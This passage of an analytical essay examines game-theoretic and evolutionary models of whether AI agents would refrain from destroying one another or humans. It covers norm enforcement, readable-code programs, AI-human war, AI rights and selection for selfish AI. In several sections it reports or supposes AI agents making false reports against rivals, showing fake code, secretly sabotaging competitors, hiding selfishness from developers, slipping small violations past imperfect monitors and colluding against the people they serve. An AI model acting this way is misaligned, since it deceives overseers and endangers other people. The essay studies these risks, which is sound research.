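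The agents in these models inherit their behaviour and do not plan. A planning agent could avoid a fight that two Hawks would get into, but it could also wait to attack until its rival was undefended and the risk was almost zero. The three agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 stayed at peace because they looked ahead. Selection could produce similar caution only after many joint attacks had ended badly for the weaker partner.

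The agents in these models also cannot negotiate. In Konrad and Morath's model, countries must accept or reject a division they did not choose. If they could bargain, even two countries that cared only about relative success could agree to divide the prize according to their chances of winning, although each would still need a reason to keep the agreement. Bystanders also never punish a killer in these models, although they can in models of enforcement.

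Natural selection also favors successful killers automatically, whereas the owners of AI agents can choose which agents to copy. They could refuse to copy any agent that had deleted another, however well it performed. Killing would then be a losing strategy even in a population of two, but the owners would be enforcing the norm from outside.

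## Evolutionary models of enforcement: which populations keep a costly norm

Owners who enforce the norm by refusing to copy killers bear the losses from enforcement. If the agents have to enforce it, the losses fall on them, and selection acts on those losses too. An agent that stops trading with a killer loses the trade, and one that attacks the killer may lose the fight. A neighbour that never kills or punishes anyone gets the same protection without these losses.

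Norm enforcement is vulnerable to second-order free-riding, in which agents follow a norm but leave punishment to others. Call an agent that follows the norm and also punishes or shuns violators an enforcer. Suppose each agent earns 3 a day and enforcement costs each enforcer 0.1 a day on average. An agent that complies without punishing earns 3, while an enforcer earns 2.9, so agents that only comply slowly replace enforcers. Once few enforcers are left, violators return. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which tests language models in a game with costly sanctions, notes that the models face the same dilemma, since each might prefer the others to pay for punishment.

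Some norms last without enforcers because breaking them hurts the violator. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) simulates a population of cars in which traffic rules compete. When two cars meet at a junction, both get 0 if they collide, a car that drives on while the other stops gets 1, and a car that stops gets 0.7. If everyone gives way to the left, a car that is equally often on either side averages 0.85. A car that never gave way would average 0.5, because it would crash half the time. A norm against destroying other agents would last in the same way if every attack hurt the attacker more than it helped, as some of the two-agent models allow, but if attackers gain from destroying a rival, enforcers have to remove that gain.

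### Punishing those who do not punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated norm enforcement in 1986. In his model, 20 agents each get four chances per generation to break a norm. A violation gives the violator 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. The chance that any given agent will see the violation varies between opportunities, and the would-be violator knows it in advance. An agent that sees a violation can give up 2 points to make the violator lose 9. Agents inherit two traits: boldness, the highest risk of being seen that they will accept, and vengefulness, the probability that they punish a violation they see. The most successful agents leave two offspring and the least successful leave none.

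Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt the model, ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and confirmed his conclusion. The model's only stable state is one in which agents break the norm whatever the risk and nobody punishes them.

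Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let agents also punish anyone who saw a violation and did not punish it. As before, the punisher lost 2 points and the punished agent lost 9. The norm held in all five of his runs, and the metanorm became a well-known solution to the second-order problem. Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm in place after 100 generations in almost every run, but it usually collapsed in longer runs.

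The norm fails because it initially deters almost all violations. If everyone is fully vengeful, the most successful level of boldness is 4/169, so agents break the norm only when each of the others has less than about a 2% chance of seeing them. In the model, an agent that ignores a violation has the same small chance of being seen doing so. It therefore avoids losing 2 points by punishing, at very little risk, and less vengeful agents do better. As they spread, punishment for ignoring violations becomes even rarer. While nobody breaks the norm, vengefulness can also decline by random drift, the same weakness that the trigger strategy and Retaliator had.

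Galan and Izquierdo found that raising the gain from a violation from 3 to 10 made the norm last in almost all runs, because agents broke it often enough that those who failed to punish were caught. Cutting the mutation rate to a tenth made the norm collapse sooner, because violations interrupted the drift away from punishing less often. This is a problem for a norm against deletion, which agents would seldom break if it worked. On the server, months might pass without an attack while owners removed enforcement routines that never seemed to do anything.

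The norm's success in Axelrod's model also depended on severe penalties. In one round, an agent could gain 3 from a violation, lose up to 171 to punishment for it and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for not punishing and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly. Collapse was also almost certain in the long run under another plausible selection rule, in which randomly chosen pairs of agents compete to reproduce. They also note that a single trait in the model controls both punishing violators and punishing agents that fail to punish. If agents could inherit the two separately, those that complied without enforcing the norm would probably spread. *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* (Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi, 2011) adds that the metanorm's success depends strongly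 on which agents interact with which.

### Competition between groups

People punish strangers at a loss to themselves, even when they will never meet them again. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) explains this partly by a difference between cooperating and punishing. Cooperating requires a sacrifice however many others cooperate, but punishing requires little once violations are rare. In a group that already complies, punishers are therefore only slightly worse off than people who comply without punishing. If groups with more punishers do better than other groups, and people copy the more successful groups, that can make up the difference.

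Biologists and psychologists disagree about whether cooperation requires competition between groups. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that modest punishment can sustain a lot of cooperation without it. Competition may still affect which norm survives. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out that punishment can stabilise any custom, including harmful ones, and attributes the spread of beneficial norms to competition between groups. AI agents could punish neighbours for failing to delete newcomers, and that norm might be as stable as one against deletion. Selection between groups would favour restraint if, for example, deletions slowed work and owners kept copying agents from the most productive servers.

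### Enforcement by refusing to trade

The most detailed model of enforcement among AI agents is in *Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Sylvain Chassang. Half the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms. In each round, every barley farm meets a hops farm at random. If both agree to trade, each gets beer; otherwise neither does. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and the others fill the vacant places in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that founded it.

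The norm is to send a share s of the beer to humans, which slows the farm's growth. If s is one half, a farm that shares invests half as much as a selfish farm with the same output. Altruists, which share and will trade with anyone, therefore die out.

Farms can resist this by choosing their trading partners, because they can read each other's principles before they trade. A first-order enforcer shares its beer and refuses any partner that does not share. A selfish farm surrounded by first-order enforcers makes no beer and cannot expand. But an altruist can easily enter this population. The enforcers accept it because it shares, and it can also trade with the occasional selfish farm that they turn away, so it never does worse than an enforcer and sometimes does better. If altruists become common, selfish farms have partners again.

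The enforcers could add a second rule to refuse partners that trade with selfish farms. But a farm could then drop the second rule while keeping the first, and nobody would refuse to deal with it. Chassang proves that adding any finite number of rules fails in the same way. Farms can drop the last rule without losing partners because no further rule protects it, and this leaves the rule before it unprotected.

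Recursive enforcement avoids this by using a rule that covers itself. A recursive enforcer shuns farms that break the norm, farms that fail to shun them, and so on without end. In practice, it refuses any partner whose principles are weaker than its own, including this one. A rare newcomer that weakens any part of the rule can trade only with others like itself. If newcomers make up a share m of the population, each can invest at most m on average, while an enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − m). The newcomers die out if

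m < (1 − s)/(2 − s),

which is one third when s is one half. A population of recursive enforcers is therefore evolutionarily stable.

The farms in this model act on the principles they inherited, whereas agents in models of reputation refrain from violations for fear of punishment. Shunning stops violators from multiplying, but only while agents need one another. Chassang acknowledges that a population cannot discipline itself this way if production becomes concentrated in a few integrated firms, and a farm that grew both crops would lose nothing from a boycott.

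### What constant mutation does

The same inequality shows why recursive enforcement is fragile. When s is one half, recursive enforcers gain on selfish farms only while they make up more than two thirds of the population. Below that, they lose ground because they turn away most potential partners and give away half of what they produce.

When mutation never stops, a finite population will occasionally switch from all enforcers to all selfish farms, or back again. Chassang works out how often each switch happens if one farm is replaced at a time and mutations are equally likely in both directions. In a population of N farms, the descendants of a single selfish mutant take over from recursive enforcers with probability

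1/(2 − s)^(N − 1).

A single enforcer takes over from selfish farms with probability

[(1 − s)/(2 − s)]^(N − 1).

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, the first is about 1 in 38 and the second is 1 in 19,683, so the selfish mutant is 512 times as likely to succeed. As mutations become very rare, the population spends only 1/513 of its time, or about 0.2%, as enforcers. The general formula for this long-run share is

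(1 − s)^(N − 1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1)],

which can never exceed (1 − s)^(N − 1). If sharing costs anything at all, the enforcers' share shrinks towards zero as the population grows, so recursive enforcement isn't stochastically stable in large populations.

| Share given away (s) | 4 farms | 10 farms | 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 28% | 0.003% |
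| 0.5 | 11% | 0.2% | Practically 0 |

Even these figures are probably optimistic because, as Chassang notes, there are far more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it.

However, the long-run share does not measure how quickly the norm would fail. By the first formula, a lone selfish mutant would take over a population of 100 recursive enforcers with a probability of about 4 in a billion billion when s is one half. If such mutants arrived one at a time, the norm would last longer than any server the agents run on. The danger is that many agents could change at once, for example because their owners all install the same update. If a third of the enforcers turned selfish together, the norm could collapse without any further unlikely events.

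### Enforcing a norm only when it has enough support

Chassang's remedy is an enforcer that applies the norm only when there are enough others like it. While these pragmatic enforcers are in the minority, they trade with everyone and send nothing to humans, so they grow as fast as selfish farms. Once they reach a first threshold, which is at least half the population, they trade only with each other. They start sharing with humans only at a second threshold, which is at least 1/(2 − s), or two thirds when s is one half. Above that, they have enough more trading partners than selfish farms to share and still grow faster.

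With these thresholds, pragmatic enforcers grow at least as fast as selfish farms, whatever their share of the population. Chassang proves that, as mutations become very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers, sharing in full, at least half of the time. The figure can be much higher. If ten farms stop trading with outsiders at 50%, start sharing at 85%, and share half their beer from 95%, the same method gives about 99%, compared with 0.2% for recursive enforcers.

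*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) used a similar idea in an earlier model of human punishment. People first give up some payoff to signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. Each punisher also loses less when more people punish together. In the main example, each of six punishers loses 1/36 of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a sixth of the lone punisher's.

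A willing punisher benefits most when its group has exactly the number of punishers required, because everyone would stop punishing if it withdrew. The second-order problem disappears in those groups but remains in groups with more punishers than they need. In the example where cooperation produces a benefit of twice its cost, punishers cannot last if they are willing to act with fewer than three others. Punishers with higher thresholds can persist alongside people who never punish, but only if they are common enough to begin with. Rare punishers can spread in the model only if group members are somewhat related. Agents built from the same AI model might meet a similar condition if they tended to work together.

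### Testing the rules with language models

Chassang also ran the farming game with an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, making the farms' decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs for each set of starting principles. Each farm kept its principles in a short written constitution. Altruists were initially told to return at least half of their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. First-order enforcers were also told to refuse partners that had not committed to returning at least 40%. Recursive enforcers had all of these instructions, plus one to refuse partners that were not selective about their own partners.

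The pragmatic enforcers were less harsh than those in the theory. They returned at least half their beer when their partner was committed to sharing and 30% when the partner was not. They applied all their trading rules only if farms had returned more than 40% of the previous round's beer on average. Otherwise they required only that a partner return something.

After each round, 40 farms were replaced. For each farm, there was also a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one principle from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. The model then revised each farm's whole list of principles. This list was the farm's only memory and also held what it had learned about seeds.

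| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| First-order enforcers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcers | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The shares, which the paper uses to measure alignment, follow the order the theory suggests. Recursive enforcers maintained a larger share than first-order enforcers, but they rejected so many trades that humans got almost the same amount of beer. Pragmatic enforcers rejected about as many trades but sent humans about a quarter more beer. The statistical evidence for that gain is borderline because there were only ten runs per group.

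Alignment declined in every treatment. In the last 20 rounds, farms descended from altruists and from both kinds of unconditional enforcer sent humans only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic farms' alignment also declined but stayed higher than the others' throughout. Farms' commitments to sharing became vaguer or more conditional, or were replaced by notes on growth and seeds, but farms rarely abandoned sharing outright. They kept refusing to trade with some partners after the sharing norm had mostly disappeared.

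Chassang repeated the experiment with the smaller open model Qwen3-8B and got the same ranking, from 16.9% for altruists to 34.4% for pragmatic enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers also came first in two single-run tests with gpt-5-mini, though in one of them first-order enforcers did better than recursive ones.

The results support the ranking better than any estimate of how long a norm would last. Chassang chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper to run. Farms could also lose the norm because the model dropped it or made it vaguer during rewriting, even if sharing put them at no disadvantage. That seems realistic for agents that edit their own instructions, but it makes it hard to tell how much selection contributed to the decline.

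### Violations too small to notice

All of this enforcement depends on farms being able to read each other's principles, which Chassang acknowledges is a strong assumption. A company can publish its model's constitution, but outsiders would struggle to check that the constitution guides every decision.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show that small errors in such checks can matter a great deal. In their model, each AI-run machine makes up to h copies of itself and uses any remaining capacity to make consumer goods. In an efficient economy h is 1, so each machine just replaces itself, but a small programming error that raises h produces a machine that could spread. Humans keep more control than in the farming game, because firms decide how much electricity each machine gets and what they will pay for it.

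If buyers understand every machine's program perfectly, they can refuse to pay for the surplus copies of a self-promoting machine, so its owner has no reason to give it enough electricity to multiply. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, all machines get the same electricity, and those that copy themselves fastest take over.

Between these extremes, buyers see how many copies a machine's maker produced, but with some error. Suppose the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies would then look abnormal only 0.5% of the time. Even if the market destroyed all of its copies whenever that happened, its line would still grow by about 0.5% a generation. A machine that makes 1.05 copies would look abnormal 12.5% of the time, and the same policy would wipe out its line. The market can therefore stop large deviations while small ones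 accumulate.

Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume. The proof requires that the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1.01 copies would look abnormal 5% of the time, and destroying its copies each time it did would be enough to contain it. The result is therefore a warning about many realistic kinds of monitoring, but not about every imperfect signal.

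Deleting an agent is easier to notice than copying 1% too much. But an agent can make its violations rare instead of small, as Axelrod's agents did when they broke the norm only when the risk was minimal. Agents may also deliberately mislead enforcers. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents filed false reports to get competitors removed. In two of three simulated settings, removing every reported agent eliminated good agents about as fast as bad ones.

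### If the norm is restraint

Chassang's norm is unusually hard to sustain because the beer sent to humans does nothing for the farms. If every farm complies, the population has less to invest than if none do. Chassang contrasts this with the norms in the 2003 model by Boyd and colleagues, which benefit the group. A non-destruction norm may be closer to the norms in that model, since agents that leave each other alone can put fewer resources into defence and keep trading.

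In the formula for the long-run share, 1 − s is the ratio of what an enforcer invests among enforcers to what a violator invests among violators. This ratio, r, is 1 if the norm leaves investment unchanged, and the population then consists of enforcers half the time. If enforcers do 10% better among themselves than violators do among themselves, r is 1.1, and the enforcers' share rises to 70% with ten agents and above 99.9% with 100. A large population therefore helps a norm that benefits the group, although it nearly eliminates one that harms the group.

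The model does not include destruction, so that result is not good evidence for McFadzean's conjecture. A selfish farm can gain from an enforcer only by trading with it, so the enforcer can protect itself by refusing to trade, but refusing would not stop another agent from deleting it. Suppose enforcers earn 3 a day from one another, and a lone deleter takes an average of 4 a day from its victims. The deleter will spread even though every enforcer refuses to trade with it. Each deletion also removes an enforcer, which brings the population closer to the point at which enforcement stops working.

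Pragmatic enforcement would also need to change, because agents that gave up restraint whenever they were in the minority would start destroying others just when the norm was weakest.

They could instead always show restraint and relax only the boycott, trading with everyone until they made up half of the population. Let s now be the fraction of growth that agents lose by showing restraint. With ten agents and s at 0.1, Chassang's method gives these enforcers a long-run share of about 98%, compared with 28% for recursive enforcers, which always boycott. If s is 0.5, the shares are about 20% and 0.2%. Agents that can rarely gain much by destroying others could therefore keep most of the benefit of pragmatic enforcement without ever suspending the norm, provided that a boycott still hurts the agents that break it.

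## Copies, readable code and unequal power: how AI systems differ from the players in the models

Economists and biologists designed most of these models for states, animals and people. These players cannot copy themselves or read each other's minds, and they usually need time to destroy a rival. AI systems differ on all three points, which makes restraint easier in some ways and harder in others.

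### Copies and backups

Hendrycks (2023) notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that an AI system could make unlimited perfect copies of itself, either as backups or to get more work done. To destroy the system, an attacker would have to find every copy. In the two-agent server game, a 15% chance that somebody restored the victim was enough to deter an attack at a discount factor of δ = 0.9, and a one-in-three chance was enough at any discount factor. If each copy has an independent 5% chance of escaping deletion, four copies are enough to reach the first threshold and eight are enough to reach the second.

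Copies can often be destroyed together, though. If one stolen password gives access to all of them, eight copies are hardly safer than one. Copies also help only if someone chooses to restore the agent, and its owner might prefer to install a newer model. An agent restored from last month's backup may not know who attacked it.

Backups can also make attackers bolder. In the earlier example of a fight to the death, retreating was worth 30 to an agent and an even fight for a prize of 10 was worth only 20. If the agent's owner would restore it four times in five after a defeat, fighting is worth 20 + 12 = 32, so it should attack. In an even fight, attacking is better than retreating when V > (1 − b)W, where V is the prize, b is the chance of restoration after a defeat and W is the value of the agent's future. If both sides have good backups, they don't have much to fear from a fight, but they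 also can't expect to eliminate each other permanently.

Copying can also shift power quickly. Suppose two sides, A and B, each have a chance of winning proportional to the number of copies they run. If A is about to go from one copy to ten while B stays at one, A's chance will rise from 1/2 to 10/11. By Powell's condition for very patient sides, B will attack first unless a fight would destroy at least 29% of all future output.

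### Speed and distance

In the server game, the losses from a day of fighting deterred agents with a discount factor below 5/6. A fight between programs might take a second and damage nothing else. The attacker would then give up 3 a day for an even chance of 8 a day, starting immediately, so attacking would be better at any discount factor. Speed also leaves the victim less time to respond, which raises the first-strike advantage. Goldstein adds in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that decision-makers make more errors when they must decide faster.

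Distance protects states because an army loses strength as it moves away from home. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a conflict between AI systems and humans, and there may be none between AI systems on the same network. If every agent within reach has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, an agent with three others in reach faces a 3% risk, but one with a thousand in reach will almost certainly be attacked. Storing backups far away is still useful.

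### Agents that think alike

If ten independent bystanders each have a 10% chance of noticing a deletion, there is a 65% chance that at least one will notice. If the bystanders are ten copies of one model reading the same log, they may all miss the same clue, so the chance that any of them notices may stay close to 10%. Punishment has the same weakness, since an excuse that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others.

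Similarity can also favour restraint. In the one-day game between A and B, an attacker gets 5 only if its partner restrains. If the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability m, the agent averages 3m by restraining and m + 5(1 − m) by attacking. Restraint is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, because its own choice does not cause its copy's choice. This reasoning also gives an agent no reason to spare agents of a different kind. Copies that trusted one another could even form the alliances that mutual distrust prevented in the three-agent models. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied architectures so that they would find it harder to act together against humans.

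The models also assume that agents want to survive. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Ending a run isn't destruction if somebody can start the same agent again, but agents that give up their runs this easily may be hard to deter with threats.

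### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each owner submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different one. His simplest example, applied to the server, has two lines:

```
If the other program's code is identical to mine, refrain.
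Otherwise, attack.
```

Two copies of this program leave each other alone and earn 3 each. An owner who submits anything else faces an attack and gets at most 1. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium even if the agents meet only once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that program games can sustain, in a single round, outcomes that normally require repetition. Program games suit a norm against destruction especially well because retaliation happens at the same time as the attack, so the victim doesn't have to survive to retaliate.

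Readable code could also solve the disarmament problem in the server game, where attacking an undefended rival was worth 70 and lasting disarmament only 40. An agent could use a program that drops its defences only for a program that would do the same. An agent that planned to attack would then face an armed rival and get 34, less than the 40 from lasting disarmament. This works only if neither agent can later change its program without the other noticing in time.

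Comparing code word for word is fragile, since one extra space would start a fight. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that try to prove what the other will do:

```
If I can prove that the other program will refrain, refrain.
Otherwise, attack.
```

Each program searches all proofs up to a fixed length and refrains from attacking only if it proves that the other will refrain. Two copies will both refrain if they can search long enough proofs. This is surprising because each copy's choice depends on the other's, which seems to leave both stuck. When Critch and colleagues presented the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would attack.

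The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If there were a short enough proof that both programs refrain, both would find it and refrain, which would make the statement "both programs refrain" true. The system in which the programs write their proofs can prove this from their code. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs refrain therefore exists, and the programs find it and refrain.

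A program that refrains unless it can prove that the other will attack seems kinder, but the same logic leads two copies of it to attack each other, because the statement that makes itself true is now "both programs attack". An owner who chose this program to give others the benefit of the doubt could end up with mutual destruction.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the suspicious program meets the kinder one. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the suspicious one attacks and the kinder one refrains. Swapping the words "refrain" and "attack" turns either program into the other, so one must attack and the other refrain. The suspicious program never refrains against an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks. The kinder program also loses to a program that always attacks if its search for a proof is too short. With a limit of ten characters, it cannot write down a proof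 that its opponent will attack, so it refrains.

A program that spares only those it can verify will also attack peaceful agents whose code it can't analyse. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards agents for being easy to understand. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and people can't prove much about that behaviour by inspecting the numbers. If language-model agents followed this rule, they would probably attack almost everyone. As with disputed reputations, refusing to deal with an agent that can't be verified would be safer than deleting it.

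Language models can at least write programs for such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that some of the models' strategies were cooperative, while others maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Critch and colleagues assume that each program receives a true copy of the other's code. If A can instead show B a peaceful program while running one that attacks, B responds to the peaceful program by not attacking, and A gets 5 instead of 3. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can always make undetectable substitutions of this kind, the only equilibrium outcomes deterministic programs can sustain are those of the ordinary game without readable code. In the one-day game, the only such outcome is mutual attack. Testing an agent's behaviour does not help if the agent can tell a test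 from a real encounter.

However, imperfect information can be enough for cooperation. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues gave eight small programs partial information about which program they were facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, from 0 to 1. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. With a threshold of 80%, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, whereas at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. With a threshold of 50%, a transparency of 0.14 or 0.07 was enough, depending on the type of information. With a threshold of 100%, programs cooperated only under full transparency.

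These thresholds apply to eight toy programs and depend partly on a convention for pairings whose outcomes remain unproven. Still, they suggest that a small loss of transparency could end restraint abruptly, and that agents will need more information when a mistake could be fatal, because they then have good reason to demand high confidence.

Duclaux and colleagues see this kind of cooperation as a danger because developers may rely on AI systems to check one another, and the systems could instead cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve. Better information might therefore stop AI systems from destroying each other without making humans any safer.

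### Would the norm protect humans?

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that having a law that both humans and AI systems accept matters more than having AI systems that share human values. He compares humans among far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and so mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could prosper for a long time if AI systems kept the peace among themselves with the same law that they applied to humans.

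AI systems might keep such a law out of self-interest, because each of them will eventually be outdated and vulnerable. Suppose an AI system would gain 1 by seizing human property now, and will own property worth 20 when it becomes outdated in ten years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, that property is worth about 7 today. The system should oppose the seizure if the precedent would raise its own risk of being robbed later by more than about 14 percentage points. But if it expects to stay up to date for thirty years, the property is worth only 0.85 today, and even the certainty of losing it would not outweigh the gain from the seizure. An AI system that its owner keeps upgrading might never expect to become vulnerable.

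This reasoning applies best when AI systems decide jointly what rule to adopt. A single system that expects the others to go ahead anyway gains nothing by staying out, since its refusal would not prevent the precedent. The precedent would also pose little danger to AI systems if they could limit it to humans. A rule that allowed AI systems to rob humans would threaten none of them, unlike a general rule that allowed the strong to rob the weak, which would eventually threaten most of them. The narrower rule is also easy to state and check, so they could agree on it more easily.

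Hendrycks expects this kind of exclusion. He argues that reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and that humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens offer them little. AI systems might keep benefiting from one another long after they stop benefiting from humans. In the balance-of-power models, the stronger agents could likewise eliminate a weak one that no coalition needed and then live in peace.

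A reader's comment on *Prefer Law to Values* objects that the law would also have to prevent any one system from gaining central power, which might be possible with many competing AI systems. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that an AI system that wanted humans to do well would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Shared values would also still protect humans once they had nothing left to trade.

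Great power doesn't necessarily lead to destruction, because the abilities that would make it easier for AI systems to eliminate humans would also make it easier to avoid them. But avoidance would not protect humans from the side effects of what AI systems do. People have wiped out species they weren't trying to harm by taking over the land those species lived on.

### War between AI systems and humanity

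Goldstein considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with human ones. As in Powell's analysis, some agreement would be better for both sides than war.

But they may disagree about the odds. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80%, each expects 56% from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein considers such disagreements especially likely between humans and AI systems, because test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there have been no earlier wars to learn from, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. Some people may also assume that AI systems will always obey, and so see no need to bargain with them.

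AI capabilities may also jump suddenly, which gives humans a reason to attack early and AI systems a reason to strike before humans do. Some compromises would shift power too. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems in every later dispute, and letting AI systems improve themselves would weaken humans in the same way.

Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against one that holds back gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing. Holding back is therefore better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes limited wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to spare in return.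 Backups create another difference between the sides, because killing a person is irreversible but deleting one copy of an AI system may not be.

His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, separating civilian from military AI systems and giving AI systems a territory of their own. But Goldstein notes that this kind of analysis no longer applies once one side is vastly stronger, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. The stronger side would then lose so little by fighting that it would have no need to bargain.

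### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also expect that human-level AI systems will by default have goals that conflict with human ones. They argue that current law would probably trap the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both. Small trades are easier to start than a grand settlement, because a side that is cheated loses only what was at stake in one trade.

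An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that giving AI systems only a right not to suffer needless harm, similar to the protection some animals have, would achieve little. Such a right would give an AI system no income to lose by going to war.

The proposal relies on the same mechanism as the earlier trade models, so it fails if AI systems can produce everything humans sell, the situation Hendrycks worries about. AI systems would also have to believe that human courts would protect their property even when humans wanted it back. The peace would sustain itself only if trade became so valuable that both sides would keep dealing honestly without the courts.

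### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems even if most developers want cooperative ones. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads it at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many kinds, base new versions on old ones and copy the most successful. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break the law, so it will sometimes do better and its owners will copy it more often. AI generations could also be far shorter than human ones.

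In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people chose which dogs reproduced and often killed the aggressive ones. Whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. AI developers decide which systems to release, change or abandon, so they can select against it. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight.

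Developers can select only for behaviour they can observe. Suppose 1% of AI agents secretly sabotage their rivals, and owners copy these saboteurs 10% more often than other agents as a result. If nobody notices, saboteurs will be in the majority after 49 generations. But if developers catch and discard more than one in eleven saboteurs in each generation, sabotage will die out. Imperfect monitoring is enough in this case because sabotage brings only a small advantage. If sabotage doubled the rate of copying, developers would have to catch more than half the saboteurs in every generation.

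An AI system that understands how developers choose might also hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system would try this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already. For natural selection to have made it selfish, selfishness would have to grow over many generations without provoking an effective response, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that. The sabotage example shows how selfishness could grow this way if developers looked only at performance.

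They agree with Hendrycks that systems which escape human control, copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money could be a grave danger to human societies. Any restraint that developers had bred into them would last only if the systems that kept it spread at least as fast as those that lost it.

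## Evidence from people and states

Modelers have to assume what each agent expects its rivals to do, but experimenters can measure what people expect. Researchers have let students permanently eliminate each other from a game, with small sums of money at stake. In some historical cases, lives or the survival of a state depended on restraint, but nobody could vary one condition at a time to see which mattered.

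### Fighting to settle the future

In 2008 McBride and Skaperdas ran an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to test their prediction that people fight more when the future matters more. In each round, a pair had 100 points to divide, and each student spent 30 points on the equivalent of arms. If both chose "split", each kept 20 points a round. If either chose "flip", a coin toss picked a winner. The winner ended the first round with 40 points and got 100 in every later round, while the loser ended the first round 30 points down and got nothing afterwards. The students knew how likely the game was to continue after each round.

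| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Adding an average of one extra round more than doubled how often students flipped. Raising the chance of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 made little further difference, even though it made flipping far more profitable. Five students never flipped, which may mean that some disliked gambling.

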